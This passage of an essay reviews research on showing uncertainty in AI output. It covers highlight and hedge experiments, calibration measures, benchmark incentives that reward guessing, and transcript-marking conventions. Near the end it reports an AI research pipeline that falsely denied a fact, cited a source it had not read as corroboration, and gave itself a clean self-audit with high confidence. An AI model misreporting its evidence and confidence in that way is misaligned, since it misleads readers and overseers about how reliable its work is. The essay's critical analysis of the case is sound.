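
Visible gaps can also make readers suspicious. Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2016) ran two experiments on belief in a conspiracy theory about TWA Flight 800, an airliner that exploded in 1996 when a mixture of fuel and air ignited. In the experiments, reported in *Classified or Coverup?*, participants read official documents about the crash, and the researchers varied whether passages were redacted. Dartmouth (2016), where Nyhan taught, warned in its summary of the finding that heavily redacted documents may fuel such beliefs instead of debunking them. Nyhan (2016) writes that when a government withholds information, people may suspect a cover-up where there is none.

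This is compatible with Do and Geyer's finding that readers trusted an answer more when it had gaps, because the gaps replaced different things. Do and Geyer removed false statements and compared the result with a text full of errors. Redaction removes information that the government has and the reader wants, and the alternative is a complete document. The likely motives also differ. A government that hides part of a crash investigation could be protecting itself, but few people would suspect a chatbot of hiding where an obscure architect lived in 1950.

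The two teams also measured different outcomes, one trust in a system and the other belief in a theory. Someone could think a chatbot honest and still guess at what it left out. If a chatbot removed doubtful passages from an answer about a disputed election or a vaccine, readers might well react more like those in Nyhan's study. No experiment in this group tested gaps in AI answers on a subject where readers already suspected concealment.

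### Colours that people like

Coloured text does better in ratings than in tests of what people do with it. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 104 IBM employees in each. Participants saw a question, an answer with errors and a reliable source text side by side. The answer appeared first without marks and then in six marked versions. These used three styles, each applied to single terms in one version and to whole phrases in another. One style coloured everything on a scale from red for false to green for true, one coloured only the doubtful parts, and one added numbers.

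Trust in the system rose with nearly every version. In the first experiment, it rose from 2.63 on a seven-point scale to between 3.21 and 3.62, even though about half of the answer was wrong. Readers can reasonably think better of a system that points out its own mistakes, but in these experiments the researchers supplied the scores. They wrote them by hand for the first experiment and, for the second, computed them by comparing the answer with a correct version, which a system that needed to show readers its errors would not have.

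Do and colleagues suggest that the marks adjusted trust in the right direction. People who had initially thought the answer inaccurate came to trust the system more, and those who had thought it accurate came to trust it less. Some of this would happen even with useless marks, because people who give an unusually high or low rating the first time tend to give a more moderate one the next. The group whose trust fell was also small, with only 17 and 13 people in the two experiments.

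The two experiments gave different results for marks on single terms. In the first, which asked about Beyoncé's films, two of the three term-level versions made the answer seem easier to check than plain text did. In the second, which used a medical question and a question about company policy, two of the three made the answers seem harder to check. The number of marks is a plausible reason for the difference. The first answer had 10 marked terms, while the others had 17 and 39, and a smaller share of those was wrong. Villavicencio's participants, who complained of visual noise, saw colour on every word above a chosen threshold.

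Colouring whole phrases was the most popular style in both experiments. In the second, it also had the highest average rating for ease of checking, 5.03 against 4.81 for plain text, but the difference was not significant. Do and colleagues did not ask participants to find the errors, so they could not test whether people checked better or only felt that they did. Everyone had also read the plain version first, and an answer may seem easier to check simply because it is being read a second time. When the professional translators corrected machine translations, highlights helped them fix planted errors, but most of them felt no benefit.

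### Do marks send readers to the source?

In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recorded what readers clicked. They asked 26 creative professionals, such as journalists, filmmakers and game writers, to develop climate stories with an AI that quoted from 162 research documents. Each person worked for 20 minutes with plain quotations and 20 minutes with quotations underlined in green, yellow or red. The colour showed how closely the words matched the source, and clicking a quotation opened the document at that place. In both versions, a numbered badge beside each quotation also led to the document.

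With the underlines, trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale, and mouse hovers over citations rose from 3.5 to 21.4 per person. Xu and colleagues take the increase in hovers as a sign of more checking, but 525 of the 555 hovers were on the underlines, which the plain version did not have. Hovers on the badges, which both versions had, fell to about one per person.

Opening a document is better evidence of checking. People opened an average of 2.6 documents with the underlines and 1.8 without, but the difference was not significant. They did make significantly more visits of under 30 seconds with the underlines. A visit that short may be enough to confirm a quotation when the link leads straight to it, but it could be too short to notice that the quotation is out of context.

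The other experiments that tracked clicks were no more encouraging. Kim's hedges did not significantly change how many people opened the links, although people in the first-person group more often reported searching the web for answers that had a hedge. None of Do and Geyer's displays significantly changed visits to Wikipedia, and Villavicencio's diagram reduced visits to sources. This weakens the case for marks, which designers often justify as a prompt to check. A mark could still help if it directed the same amount of checking to the right passages. The diagram may have done this, and Xu's participants hovered over each low-confidence underline more than three times on average, but less than once over each green one.

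The underlines were also unusually accurate. The software searched the documents for each quotation and lowered the score if the words differed, rather than asking the model how sure it was. Of the AI's 1,340 quotations, 84 had a yellow or red underline. Xu and colleagues checked those 84 by hand and found that 79 were faulty, including 37 that the AI had made up and 36 that it had attributed to the wrong source. They did not check the quotations underlined in green, so the number of faulty ones among them is unknown.

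A green line means only that the words are in the document. One participant found material about hydrogen "misleading and not factually correct", and an accurate quotation from an outdated report would also be green. Xu and colleagues did not record whether the writers noticed the 79 faulty quotations or left them in their scripts.

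## Whether a language model can place the marks truthfully

Xu's underlines were accurate because the software could search the documents for each quotation. A chatbot that answers from memory has no document to search, so marks on its answers have to rely on an estimate of its confidence. A human transcriber marks a word because the sound was faint or the ink had faded. A language model's marks could instead be based on the probabilities it computes as it writes, how much its answers vary when someone repeats the question, or its own statement of how sure it is.

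### Three measures of confidence

Token probability is the easiest measure to obtain, because the model already computes it. When a speech recogniser reaches the dose in the voicemail, it might assign "fifty" a probability of 0.55, "fifteen" 0.42 and everything else 0.03. It writes "fifty", and a program can attach the 0.55 to that word.

Many words consist of several tokens, so the program also needs a rule for combining their probabilities. Villavicencio and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the token probabilities and converted the average back into a probability. Suppose a model writes "hydralazine" as "hydr", "ala" and "zine", with probabilities of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.98, because "hydroxyzine" was about as likely after "hydr". The probability of the whole word is the product of these, 0.49. The averaging rule gives 0.79, so the shading would show 21 percent doubt instead of 51. The rule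 keeps words from looking doubtful just because they are long, but it understates doubt about a single token.

A program measures agreement by collecting many answers to the same question and counting how many support the original. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) used 20 extra answers and had a second model compare each with the original. Support counted as 1, a contradiction as 0 and an omission as 0.5. If the original answer gives the dose as 50 mg, and 12 extra answers support that, four contradict it and four omit the dose, the confidence is (12 + 2)/20, or 0.70.

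Asking a model the same question several times can reveal that an answer stated as fact is a guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in the autumn. However, comparing answers cannot reveal the right one if the model is wrong every time. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, although the right answer is 1.

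Verbalised confidence is a figure, such as "95 percent", that the model writes beside its answer. The model generates this figure like any other text, so it may not match the other two measures. Studies cited in *MetaFaith* found that stated confidence tends to cluster in a narrow range, but they differ on whether it improves on token probabilities. The same "50" in the voicemail could therefore get 55 percent by one measure, 70 by another and 95 by the third.

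### When a low probability is only a choice of words

Suppose a model is summarising the voicemail for the nurse and is about to write "twice" in "He takes it twice a day". It might give "twice" a probability of 0.52, "two" (as in "two times a day") 0.44 and "three" 0.04. "Twice" then looks slightly more doubtful than "fifty" did, although 96 percent of the probability is on wordings that mean the same thing. A program that marked every word with a probability below 0.6 would mark both words, but only the mark on "fifty", the dose, would be useful to the nurse.

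The problem grows with the length of the answer because, as Kalai and colleagues note, there can be exponentially many ways to phrase a correct response. If a model has two equally good wordings at each of ten points, it can write 1,024 versions of the same answer, each with a probability of about 0.001. Comparing answers for agreement avoids most of this problem because the second model compares meanings. But this method requires many extra answers, and the second model can make mistakes.

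A high token probability can mislead too, because it depends on the words the model has already written. Suppose a model gives "clonidine" and "Klonopin" similar probabilities, writes "Klonopin" and adds that the drug treats seizures. Every word of the added sentence could have a high probability, since Klonopin does treat seizures. Shading each word by its probability would mark the drug's name at most, though the added sentence is irrelevant if the patient takes clonidine.

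In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, token probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers did. These probabilities are more useful for deciding which answers to check than for showing which word in an answer is wrong.

### Do hedges match the measured confidence?

Researchers distinguish two kinds of calibration. Factual calibration compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. Faithful calibration compares the confidence its wording expresses with the confidence researchers measure, usually by checking how often its repeated answers agree. A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times and calls it "definitely" right is faithfully calibrated but factually miscalibrated.

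In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten sets of questions to see whether the certainty of their wording matched the consistency of their answers. A judging model rated how decisive each claim sounded, from 0 to 1, and a program compared that rating with how well extra answers agreed with the claim. The score was 1 minus the average gap between the two. Their example, "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", contains two claims. If the first is rated 1 for decisiveness and every extra answer supports it, its gap is 0. If "possibly" brings the second claim's rating down to 0.4 and agreement on 1961 is 0.9, its gap is 0.5. The average gap is then 0.25, and the score is 0.75. Unnecessary hedging lowers the score as much as unjustified certainty does when the gap is the same size.

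When not instructed to express uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. They often used no hedges, even when their answers varied widely. With the best of four simple instructions for each set of questions, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. The exact wording of the instruction made little difference.

These scores are worse than they look. The final score gives equal weight to every level of confidence, so a model that never hedges should get about 0.5. A model that attached the same middling hedge to every answer would get about 0.75, which is more than any of the 16 models averaged, but its hedges would not help a reader tell which answers were less certain.

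*MetaFaith* also offers a remedy, a longer instruction that encourages the model to reflect on its confidence before it answers. The instruction raised scores by up to 61 percent, and human judges preferred its results to those of a simple instruction 83 percent of the time. Techniques designed to improve factual calibration often lowered scores. One cut GPT-4o mini's score on a set of trivia questions from 0.57 to 0.13.

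Newer models have replaced those in the 2025 tests, and training can do more than instructions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) had models write several answers to each question, with a numerical confidence for every sentence. The training rewarded answers whose numbers were close to the measured agreement. Among the better answers, it gave extra weight to those where the model had correctly predicted how many of its numbers would be close. A second model then turned the numbers into hedges that suited the text.

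Trained on a single dataset, the models achieved the best faithful calibration yet across ten tasks without losing accuracy. Because the main target is agreement, a model could learn to be confident about a mistake it always makes. The reward also includes terms for correct answers and for confidence that matches correctness, which should limit this risk.

### Does "probably" have a fixed meaning?

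A model could use "probably" differently from people and still use it consistently. Its developer could then publish a key, like the likelihood lexicon for American intelligence reports. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether such a key would work for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each phrase, they averaged the agreement on the sentences in which a model used it, then measured how far that average was from the agreement on new sentences with the same phrase.

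For GPT-5, the error averaged 0.11 when the new questions came from the same set and 0.26 when they came from a different one. If "I think" went with an agreement of 0.8 on one set, a reader who applied that figure to another set could easily be off by 26 points. A key for GPT-5 would therefore need separate figures for each subject. Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower errors, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases differed very little in average agreement, so a key for it would be easy to get right but give the reader almost no information.

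Most of the models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one set of questions to the next, but much of that consistency came from counting "no hedge" as one of the phrases. When Liu and Cohan removed it, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it hardly changed for one small model. For many models, then, the presence of a hedge is more informative than the choice between hedges such as "probably" and "possibly". An instruction to reflect on confidence, of the kind tested in *MetaFaith*, made the phrases even harder to tell apart.

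People also read uncertainty phrases differently from how models use them. Liu and Cohan found that the gap between a model's measured confidence and how decisive people find its wording was widest for the phrases with the highest average agreement. A model may routinely add "I think" to an answer it would give every time, while the reader takes the phrase as a warning. Similarly, in the MIT-led study of certainty phrases, GPT-4o looked worse calibrated under human definitions of the phrases than under its own. Neither study establishes how much models and people differ on each word.

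### Why models guess instead of leaving a blank

A model may have information about its own uncertainty and still not show it, because its training has rewarded guesses. Kalai and colleagues proved that under the usual right-or-wrong scoring, "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs. Of the ten influential tests they examined, nine score answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rate "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains an invented fact.

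Adding a separate test for hallucination does little to reduce the incentive to guess. If two models have the same knowledge, but one answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will score higher on nearly every major test. A company that wants to top the rankings therefore has a reason to release that model. Letting models search the web doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better than "I don't know" when the search fails.

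Kalai and colleagues propose printing a confidence threshold in each question and basing the penalty for a wrong answer on it. If the threshold is *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 75 percent, the penalty is 3 points (the paper gives 2, apparently by mistake). Someone who is 50 percent sure of the dose would expect 0.5 − 0.5 × 3, or −1 point, from guessing, and should leave the answer blank. Someone who is 90 percent sure would expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3, or 0.6 points, and should answer. An examiner can also raise the threshold and see whether the model answers fewer questions and gets a larger share of them right, without interpreting its hedges.

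The proof concerns the best strategy on a test, and the paper includes no experiment in which new grading made a model more candid. Recent results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge designed to penalise guessing, at least show that the tendency to guess is not fixed. When Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched the test, all but three of the models it first tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one to a difficult question.

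The current version has 3,000 questions. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those that it answered wrongly instead of declining. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent with GPT-6 Astra, without losing accuracy. The later figures come from Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

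| Model | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The rate rose again between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although the newer model scored five points higher on the company's overall index. A more capable model is not always more likely to leave a blank.

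The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, not among all the answers it gives. Suppose a model gets 60 questions in 100 right and has a rate of 59 percent. It answers about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and declines 16, so about 28 percent of the answers it gives are wrong. A second model with 50 right answers and a rate of 4 percent gives two wrong answers and declines 48 questions, so about 4 percent of its answers are wrong. The first model would suit someone who can check the answers, because it gets more questions right, but someone who can't check them would be better off with the second. A model's rate can also make it look better than it is, because declining questions it could have answered correctly lowers the rate.

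Artificial Analysis' rankings now give models some credit for not guessing. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10 percent of the overall index and avoiding hallucination another 5 percent. For a model that gets half the questions right and guesses wrongly on half the rest, another guess raises the expected index score only if it has about a two-in-three chance of being right. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's high overall score to fewer hallucinations. But another 10 percent of the index comes from a knowledge and reasoning test that appears to count only right answers, so guessing on that test can still raise a model's score.

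### Words taken from the source and words supplied

Judging whether a text is faithful to its source needs a different measure. Where truck noise covers a word in the voicemail, a recogniser could write "twice" and give it a high probability because people often take tablets twice a day. That probability combines evidence from the sound with the model's expectations about language, so it doesn't show that the word was audible. This may be why a measure of how unexpected a text is did little to identify invented words in the HALAS recordings.

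A program could try to separate words the recording supports from words the recogniser supplied by comparing each word's probability with the sound and with that moment silenced. If "twice" has a probability of 0.80 with the sound and 0.78 without it, the recogniser has in effect supplied the word. If "fifty" rises from 0.30 without the sound to 0.55 with it, the recording supports the word but leaves it uncertain.

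In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) examined how much models rely on the page when they transcribe printed editions of Ancient Greek and Arabic texts. They made controlled changes to characters and compared five open-weight models with two traditional recognition programs. In both languages, every model departed further from the displayed text than either traditional program. Similar errors could depend on the image to very different degrees, so an editor can't tell from a wrong word alone whether the model misread the page or guessed. Adjustments made while the models were running often had opposite effects in the two languages, which makes a general fix unlikely for now.

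Ordinary accuracy tests can hide this fault. Gardella and colleagues point out that many such tests use clean scans of modern documents, where knowing the language is almost as good as reading the page. On a damaged page, the same knowledge leads a model to invent plausible text. In their Uruguayan test, an instruction to mark unreadable text did not reliably prevent this.

Training may work better than instructions here too. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) introduces a test made of artificially degraded identity cards, invoices and prescriptions, with labels that show which parts of each image are still reliable. Models often failed to detect illegible text and invented a reading. The researchers reduced these inventions by training a model with rewards that took account of unclear areas and taught it when to refuse. Real damage is less predictable than simulated damage, so the improvement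 may be smaller on old paper records.

Other researchers look for signs of uncertainty in the model instead of asking it to report them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) uses probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to decide when it should decline to transcribe text in an image. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025) moves a window along a transcript produced by a GPT model and measures how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible tokens. A wide spread would point an editor to "fifteen or fifty", but this method could miss a "twice" that the model supplied with high probability.

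Placing the marks truthfully is easiest when the source is a text document, because a program can search it for the exact words, as Xu's program did. If the model paraphrases, a person or program must judge whether the document supports the new wording. A recording has no text to search. No published study appears to have tested whether a speech recogniser can label each word as heard or supplied. Whisper's internal activity did separate speech from other sounds, however, so the model already contains some of the information such labels would need.

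## Which conventions carry over to AI output

Even when software marks uncertainty accurately, readers may not know what the mark means, or may never see it if someone has pasted the text elsewhere without it. The professions' marks differ in how easily readers understand them, how well they survive copying, and who is responsible for them.

| Mark | What it reports | Who answers for it | Do readers have a key? | Copied as plain text | Tests on readers |
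|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court: "(indiscernible)" | Speech missing from the record | Whoever signs the certificate | Needs none | Survives | None published |
| Court: "(ph)", "[sic]" | A guessed spelling; the speaker's slip | Whoever signs the certificate | In the court's manual | Survives | None published |
| Medical note: blank | A missing or queried word | The doctor who signs | Needs none | Survives | None published |
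| Radiology: "probable" | How likely a diagnosis is | The radiologist | Seldom | The word survives | Surveys; readers often disagree |
| Inscription: brackets and dots | Restored or doubtful letters | The named editor | In the edition | Dots are easily lost | None published |
| FBIS: "(?fifty)" | A guess at an unclear word | The agency | On the last page | The mark survives, the key doesn't | None published |
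| King James Bible: italics | Words the translators supplied | Translators and later editors | Seldom | Lost | Anecdotes only |
| Translator's note | What is illegible, or where a fact came from | The translator who certifies | Needs none | Survives | None published |
| Intelligence: "likely" | How probable an event is | The analyst's agency | In a separate table | The word survives, the key doesn't | Experiments; a printed range helps |
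| Intelligence: "high confidence" | How well founded a judgement is | The analyst's agency | Sometimes | Survives | A few; readers link it to likelihood |
| Admiralty Code: "B5" | Quality of source and information | Whoever grades the report | In training | Survives, but means nothing without the key | Studies; users merge the two grades |

Researchers have tested likelihood words far more than any other mark here, and mostly found that readers misunderstand them. The marks that "need no key" look better partly because nobody has tested them. Most people should understand "inaudible" because it is an ordinary word, but that is only a judgement about the wording.

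### Four tests

Before borrowing a mark, a developer can check whether the system can detect when it applies, whether readers will understand it without training, whether it survives copying and conversion, and whether someone is responsible for it.

"(Indiscernible)" does well on the second and third criteria but only fairly on the first, because speech recognisers often transcribe noise as words. A medical blank has the same strengths, but it also depends on the author coming back to fill it in.

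Software can easily add "(ph)" to every name it has not matched against a list, without estimating its own confidence. Few readers outside a court know the abbreviation, so the software could write "spelling unchecked" instead.

"[Sic]" is harder to carry over to AI output. A program could often find that a word is wrong by looking up a drug's uses, but the error may be in the program's own transcription. FBIS's "[as received]" is a better model because it is a weaker claim.

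The dots and brackets of the Leiden Conventions fail the second test. The dots often fail the third too, because converters and screens lose them. Italics, colours and shading also disappear in plain text. The conventions' distinction between letters the editor saw and letters the editor inferred is worth carrying over, and software can store it as data and display it in words.

FBIS's "(?fifty)" survives copying, and most people would probably recognise the question mark as doubt, but it has room for only one candidate. A translator's note could give two candidates or the source of a fact, and it easily passes the second and third tests. Software can add such a note truthfully if it has kept a record of where it looked.

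Likelihood words remain when text is copied, but they need a printed range beside them, and many readers ignore the range even when it is there. Models are also poor at choosing between these words, so two levels of doubt are easier to justify than the seven on the American intelligence scale. Confidence levels are worse, since even the American agencies disagreed about what "moderate" meant. Letter and number grades for sources fail the second test, but a plain description such as "clinic drug list, updated in May" passes it.

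No mark passes the fourth test by itself. A court reporter who writes "(indiscernible)" has signed the transcript, but nobody vouches for the same word from a speech recogniser until a person checks the text. Software can't supply a certificate, but it can print "nobody has checked this" and leave space for the checker's name.

### The voicemail as a marked transcript

Here is the clinic voicemail again, with marks chosen to do as well as possible on these tests.

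> Nobody has checked this automated transcript. The software added the notes in square brackets. Unmarked words may also be wrong.
>
> Hi, this is Ana Reyes [spelling unchecked], I'm calling about my father. He's on hydroxyzine [as heard; this is an antihistamine] for his blood pressure, [sounds like fifteen or fifty] milligrams, [inaudible for half a second because of truck noise] a day. He hasn't missed any doses, but since Sunday he's been dizzy when he stands up. Could somebody call me back?

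The transcript begins with a warning about unmarked words because marks on some words can reassure people about the rest, as word-level shading seems to have done in the medical experiment. Someone who copies only the middle of the transcript will lose the warning, so the notes in the text have to make sense without it.

"As heard" means that the software did not swap one drug name for another. The recogniser could still have misheard the caller, who may not have said "hydroxyzine". The note then gives the reason for the flag, because a nurse in a hurry may not notice the mismatch. It leaves out hydralazine because the nurse may want to replay the message with an open mind.

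The note on the dose gives both possible numbers. It replaces the number in the text, so nobody can delete a question mark and leave a "50" that looks certain. The numbers are written as words because "fifteen or fifty" shows that they sound alike, whereas a reader could mistake "15 or 50" for a range. Printing both numbers does influence what someone hears when they replay the recording, but the nurse has a better check here, which is to ring the caller.

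The transcript gives no candidate for the word covered by the truck noise, because "twice" would be a guess. It does give the length of the gap, which software can measure and which the mark "(indiscernible)" leaves out. "He hasn't missed any doses" has no mark because the caller said it clearly.

Current speech recognisers may not be able to produce this transcript. The gap is the hardest part, because a recogniser that can't distinguish words in the audio from words it supplied will print "twice" without a note, and the warning at the top will be the nurse's only protection.

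Once the nurse has called back, a new note can replace the old one, giving the source of the dose and the person responsible for it: "50 milligrams [Ana Reyes read this from the bottle by phone, 3:40 pm; J. Lin, RN]".

### The voicemail as a marked summary

A summary has no obligation to keep the caller's words in order, so it can put the doubts into ordinary sentences.

> Ana Reyes (spelling unchecked) called about her father. She says he has been dizzy on standing since Sunday, takes hydroxyzine for his blood pressure and has not missed any doses. The dose is unclear on the recording and could be fifteen or fifty milligrams. How often he takes it is inaudible. She would like a call back. The software adds, from outside the message, that hydroxyzine is an antihistamine and that a drug with a similar name, hydralazine, treats high blood pressure. Whoever calls back can ask for the drug's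 name, strength and directions, read from the label.

"She says" marks what follows in the summary as the speaker's claims. The transcript did not need the phrase because everyone knows that a transcript records what the speaker said, but in a summary, "he has not missed any doses" reads like an established fact. Using "she says" once for all three claims is less tiring to read than hedging each one.

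The summary names hydralazine, although the transcript does not. By this point the nurse needs to know which drug the father takes, and the label is better evidence of that than the recording or the daughter's memory. The suggestion has its own paragraph because readers could mistake an inference in the middle of a summary for something the caller said. Asking the daughter to read out the label also keeps the nurse from prompting her with "Do you mean hydralazine?"

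The word "probably" does not appear, even though the software might rate "fifty" as more likely. "Probably fifty" could lead the nurse to write down 50, when a single phone call would remove the doubt. Words like "probably" help when someone must act without an answer.

The summarising program also needs a transcript with the doubts marked, because it can't restore doubts that a plain transcript has already left out. A second program can then check that each marked doubt appears in the summary or concerns something the summary omitted.

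### Answers with no source text

Suppose the nurse now asks a chatbot whether hydralazine can make people dizzy when they stand up, and it answers from memory. "[As heard]" and "[illegible]" don't apply, because there is no recording or page for them to refer to. Marks of fidelity suit transcripts, translations and summaries because each of these has a source that a reader could in principle consult. An answer from memory can only be true or false, so the useful marks are those that give the likelihood that it is true or describe where it came from.

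A range from an official lexicon would be a poor way to mark likelihood in AI output unless somebody had measured how often answers marked with it were right. A nurse learns more from "right about seven times in ten on drug questions like this" than from "likely", and the developer can check the figure. It has to come from similar questions, since a figure measured on another subject could be far off.

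The Admiralty Code would not help much. Every answer from memory has the same source, whose reliability on a new question is hard to judge, so most answers would get the same reliability rating, F.

If the chatbot searches for documents first, marks of fidelity become possible again, because a program can check whether the leaflet contains the words the chatbot attributes to it. The leaflet may still be out of date, so the answer should also give its publisher and year. Armstrong, Anderson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Uncertainty in LLM Outputs for Trust Calibration Through Visualization and User Interface Design* that an unsupported claim may be invented, learned in training or drawn from a source that was not recorded, and that nobody can tell which from the claim alone. Where the program finds no support for a sentence, it can print "no source found", which is accurate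 in all three cases.

### Designs for intelligence analysts

Armstrong and colleagues spent a year designing marks for AI summaries of intercepted speech and text, with funding from the US Department of Defense. They worked with language analysts, computer scientists and psychologists, and narrowed about 150 visual studies down to eight styles. These mark doubtful text by striking it through, fading it, covering it with television static, partly filling it with colour, adding a pattern, blurring it, underlining it with a zigzag or changing its font weight. Each style has three strengths, for doubts that are "conceivable", "likely" or "obvious".

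They also sorted the ways a summary can mislead into five types:

- **Meaning.** The model misreads a technical, cultural or uncommon term.
- **Reference.** It connects "he" or "there" to the wrong person or place.
- **Conjecture.** It completes partial information without admitting it.
- **Credibility.** It takes a joke, a manipulation or an apparent lie at face value.
- **Evidence.** It makes a claim that no available source supports.

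Their main example is an invented recording. One speaker mentions "the Avalon secretary", then comes "[indecipherable audio, 5′23″]", and then an unidentified voice says that "he plans to make an ultimatum". A summary that says the Secretary of Labor is preparing an ultimatum makes two mistakes of reference. It assumes that "he" is the secretary, although over five minutes separate the two mentions, and it adds "Labor", apparently because of an earlier mention of union bosses. A summary that reports the ultimatum and says a gap in the audio makes it unclear who will make it is accurate and needs no mark. The voicemail summary likewise says that the dose is unclear.

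The marks would come from a proposed system with three AI roles. One improves the analyst's question, for example by removing a built-in assumption. Another writes the summary from retrieved documents, and the third checks the summary against those documents and flags doubtful passages. Clicking a flagged passage shows the type of doubt, the relevant source and a chat about it. The analyst chooses how much to flag, balancing false alarms against missed errors, and makes the final judgement. The design therefore does better on the fourth test than most chatbots.

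It does less well on the other three. The prototype only simulates the AI, so nobody knows whether the checking model would flag the right passages. All eight styles disappear from plain text, although the design includes an export that records the alerts. In three styles, the most doubtful text is almost or entirely unreadable until the analyst moves the cursor over it, which is impossible on paper. The word "likely" is also awkward for these users, because in their own reports it describes the chance of an event, while here it means that a passage is likely to be doubtful.

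Armstrong and colleagues say they have not validated the marks or the five types. Rebecca Planchart, one of the designers, writes in *Developing visual conventions for explainable LLM outputs in intelligence analysis summaries* that the analysts preferred simple marks such as strikethrough and fading. But in the experiments on AI answers, people often liked marks that did little to improve their accuracy.

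Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, compared the probability words that Western agencies use with two visual scales, one varying in thickness and the other in darkness. Analysts distinguished probabilities better with words than with thickness, but no better than with darkness. This slightly favours fading text over changing its font weight, though the result may not transfer to marks on text. Words also have the advantage of surviving when text is copied.

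### Verdicts in ICD 203 terms

W. Phillip Moore, an infrastructure engineer, runs a website of articles that he researches with AI. He borrows the terms of ICD 203, the American intelligence directive, without the visual design. He prompts a model to search for evidence about a claim, score the sources, audit its own work and give a verdict from the directive's scale, along with a confidence level. The site's introduction, *The Infrastructure Mindset*, promises that "every factual claim is independently verified".

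On March 13, 2026, one run checked a claim about ICD 203, including that its scale runs from "Remote" to "Almost certain". *R0002/2026-03-13/C001 — Assessment* (2026) rated the claim "Likely (55-80%)" with high confidence. It confirmed the scale's percentages but wrongly stated that "Remote" is not an ICD 203 term. "Remote" is the first term in the second of the directive's two sets.

The supporting files show how this happened. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not read the directive's PDF, so it relied on an ODNI web page that, according to the report, "reproduces the same content". The page lists the directive's nine standards for good analysis but has no probability scale. In the evidence entry for the denial, *SRC02/E02*, the URL field contains "Not captured — experimental run". The report nevertheless cites agreement among several sources, and its *Self-Audit* section lists a low risk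 of bias in all four areas and no flags.

On March 31, Moore ran a related set of claims three times. *R0052 — Methodology Claims* (2026) lists the model as "unknown" for two of the runs. One claim was that each point on the scale has two names. One report, *R0052/2026-03-31/C009 — Assessment* (2026), rated it "Almost certain (95-99%)", again with high confidence. The accompanying *Claim Definition* gives "Almost no chance" and "Remote" as one such pair.

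The verdict was right but weakly supported. The report describes its evidence as "authoritative primary sources", but it cites a copy of the scale on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and a Penn State course page. The extract from the GitHub copy gives only one name for each point, and the course material, *Week 3 Readings and Video*, appears only to link to the directive. Another report from the same day, *C009 — ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026), quotes both names from GitHub but notes that the model had not read the PDF directly.

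So a false denial and a correct but poorly supported verdict both came with "high confidence". Two verdicts are too few to show how often the site is wrong, and Moore's article, *The Truth is Out There. But How Do You Find It?*, prints the scale correctly. He also deserves credit for publishing the files, because nobody could have traced the error without them. But the first report has no correction attached, and a reader who finds only that report has no reason to look for the second.

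A separate problem is that the reports use ICD 203's likelihood words, which express the chance of an event, to describe how much of a claim is correct. The first report uses "Likely" to mean that a claim is largely correct apart from two wrong labels. *R0053/2026-03-31-02* (2026) rates a claim "Roughly even chance (45-55%)" because it considers half of the claim right and half wrong. It had eliminated the other two hypotheses, so the probability of the remaining one should be close to 100 percent. A reader who knows the directive would think the evidence was evenly balanced, when the model had reached a firm conclusion. "Partly correct", followed by what is wrong, would have been clearer.

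Moore extends the scale to 0 and 100 percent for facts that anyone can verify by counting or looking them up, and calls it "dishonest precision" to force such facts into the ordinary bands. Whether "remote" appears in an eight-page directive is that kind of fact, and settling it required opening the document.

### Borrowed authority

One objection to this borrowing is that professional marks carry a reputation that AI output has not earned. A prompt can copy American analysts' table of terms, but not the organisational arrangements that support their use. ODNI requires agencies to train analysts in the standards every year, review their reports against them and name someone to handle analysts' concerns. An ombuds hears complaints of bias or political pressure. In *The Truth is Out There. Now Go Find It*, Moore himself writes that an analyst who ignores the standards faces professional consequences,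 and that "AI brings none of that".

The objection shouldn't rule out the words themselves. In *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques*, the cybersecurity organisation CIS already uses much the same scale, including "Remote", and prints a key for its readers. Analysts may also use the scale less than its reputation suggests. A commentator in The Cipher Brief argues that they seldom consult it and find it cumbersome, though that is one person's view. No published experiment appears to have tested whether readers trust an AI verdict more when it is worded in intelligence terms, so the size of the effect is unknown.

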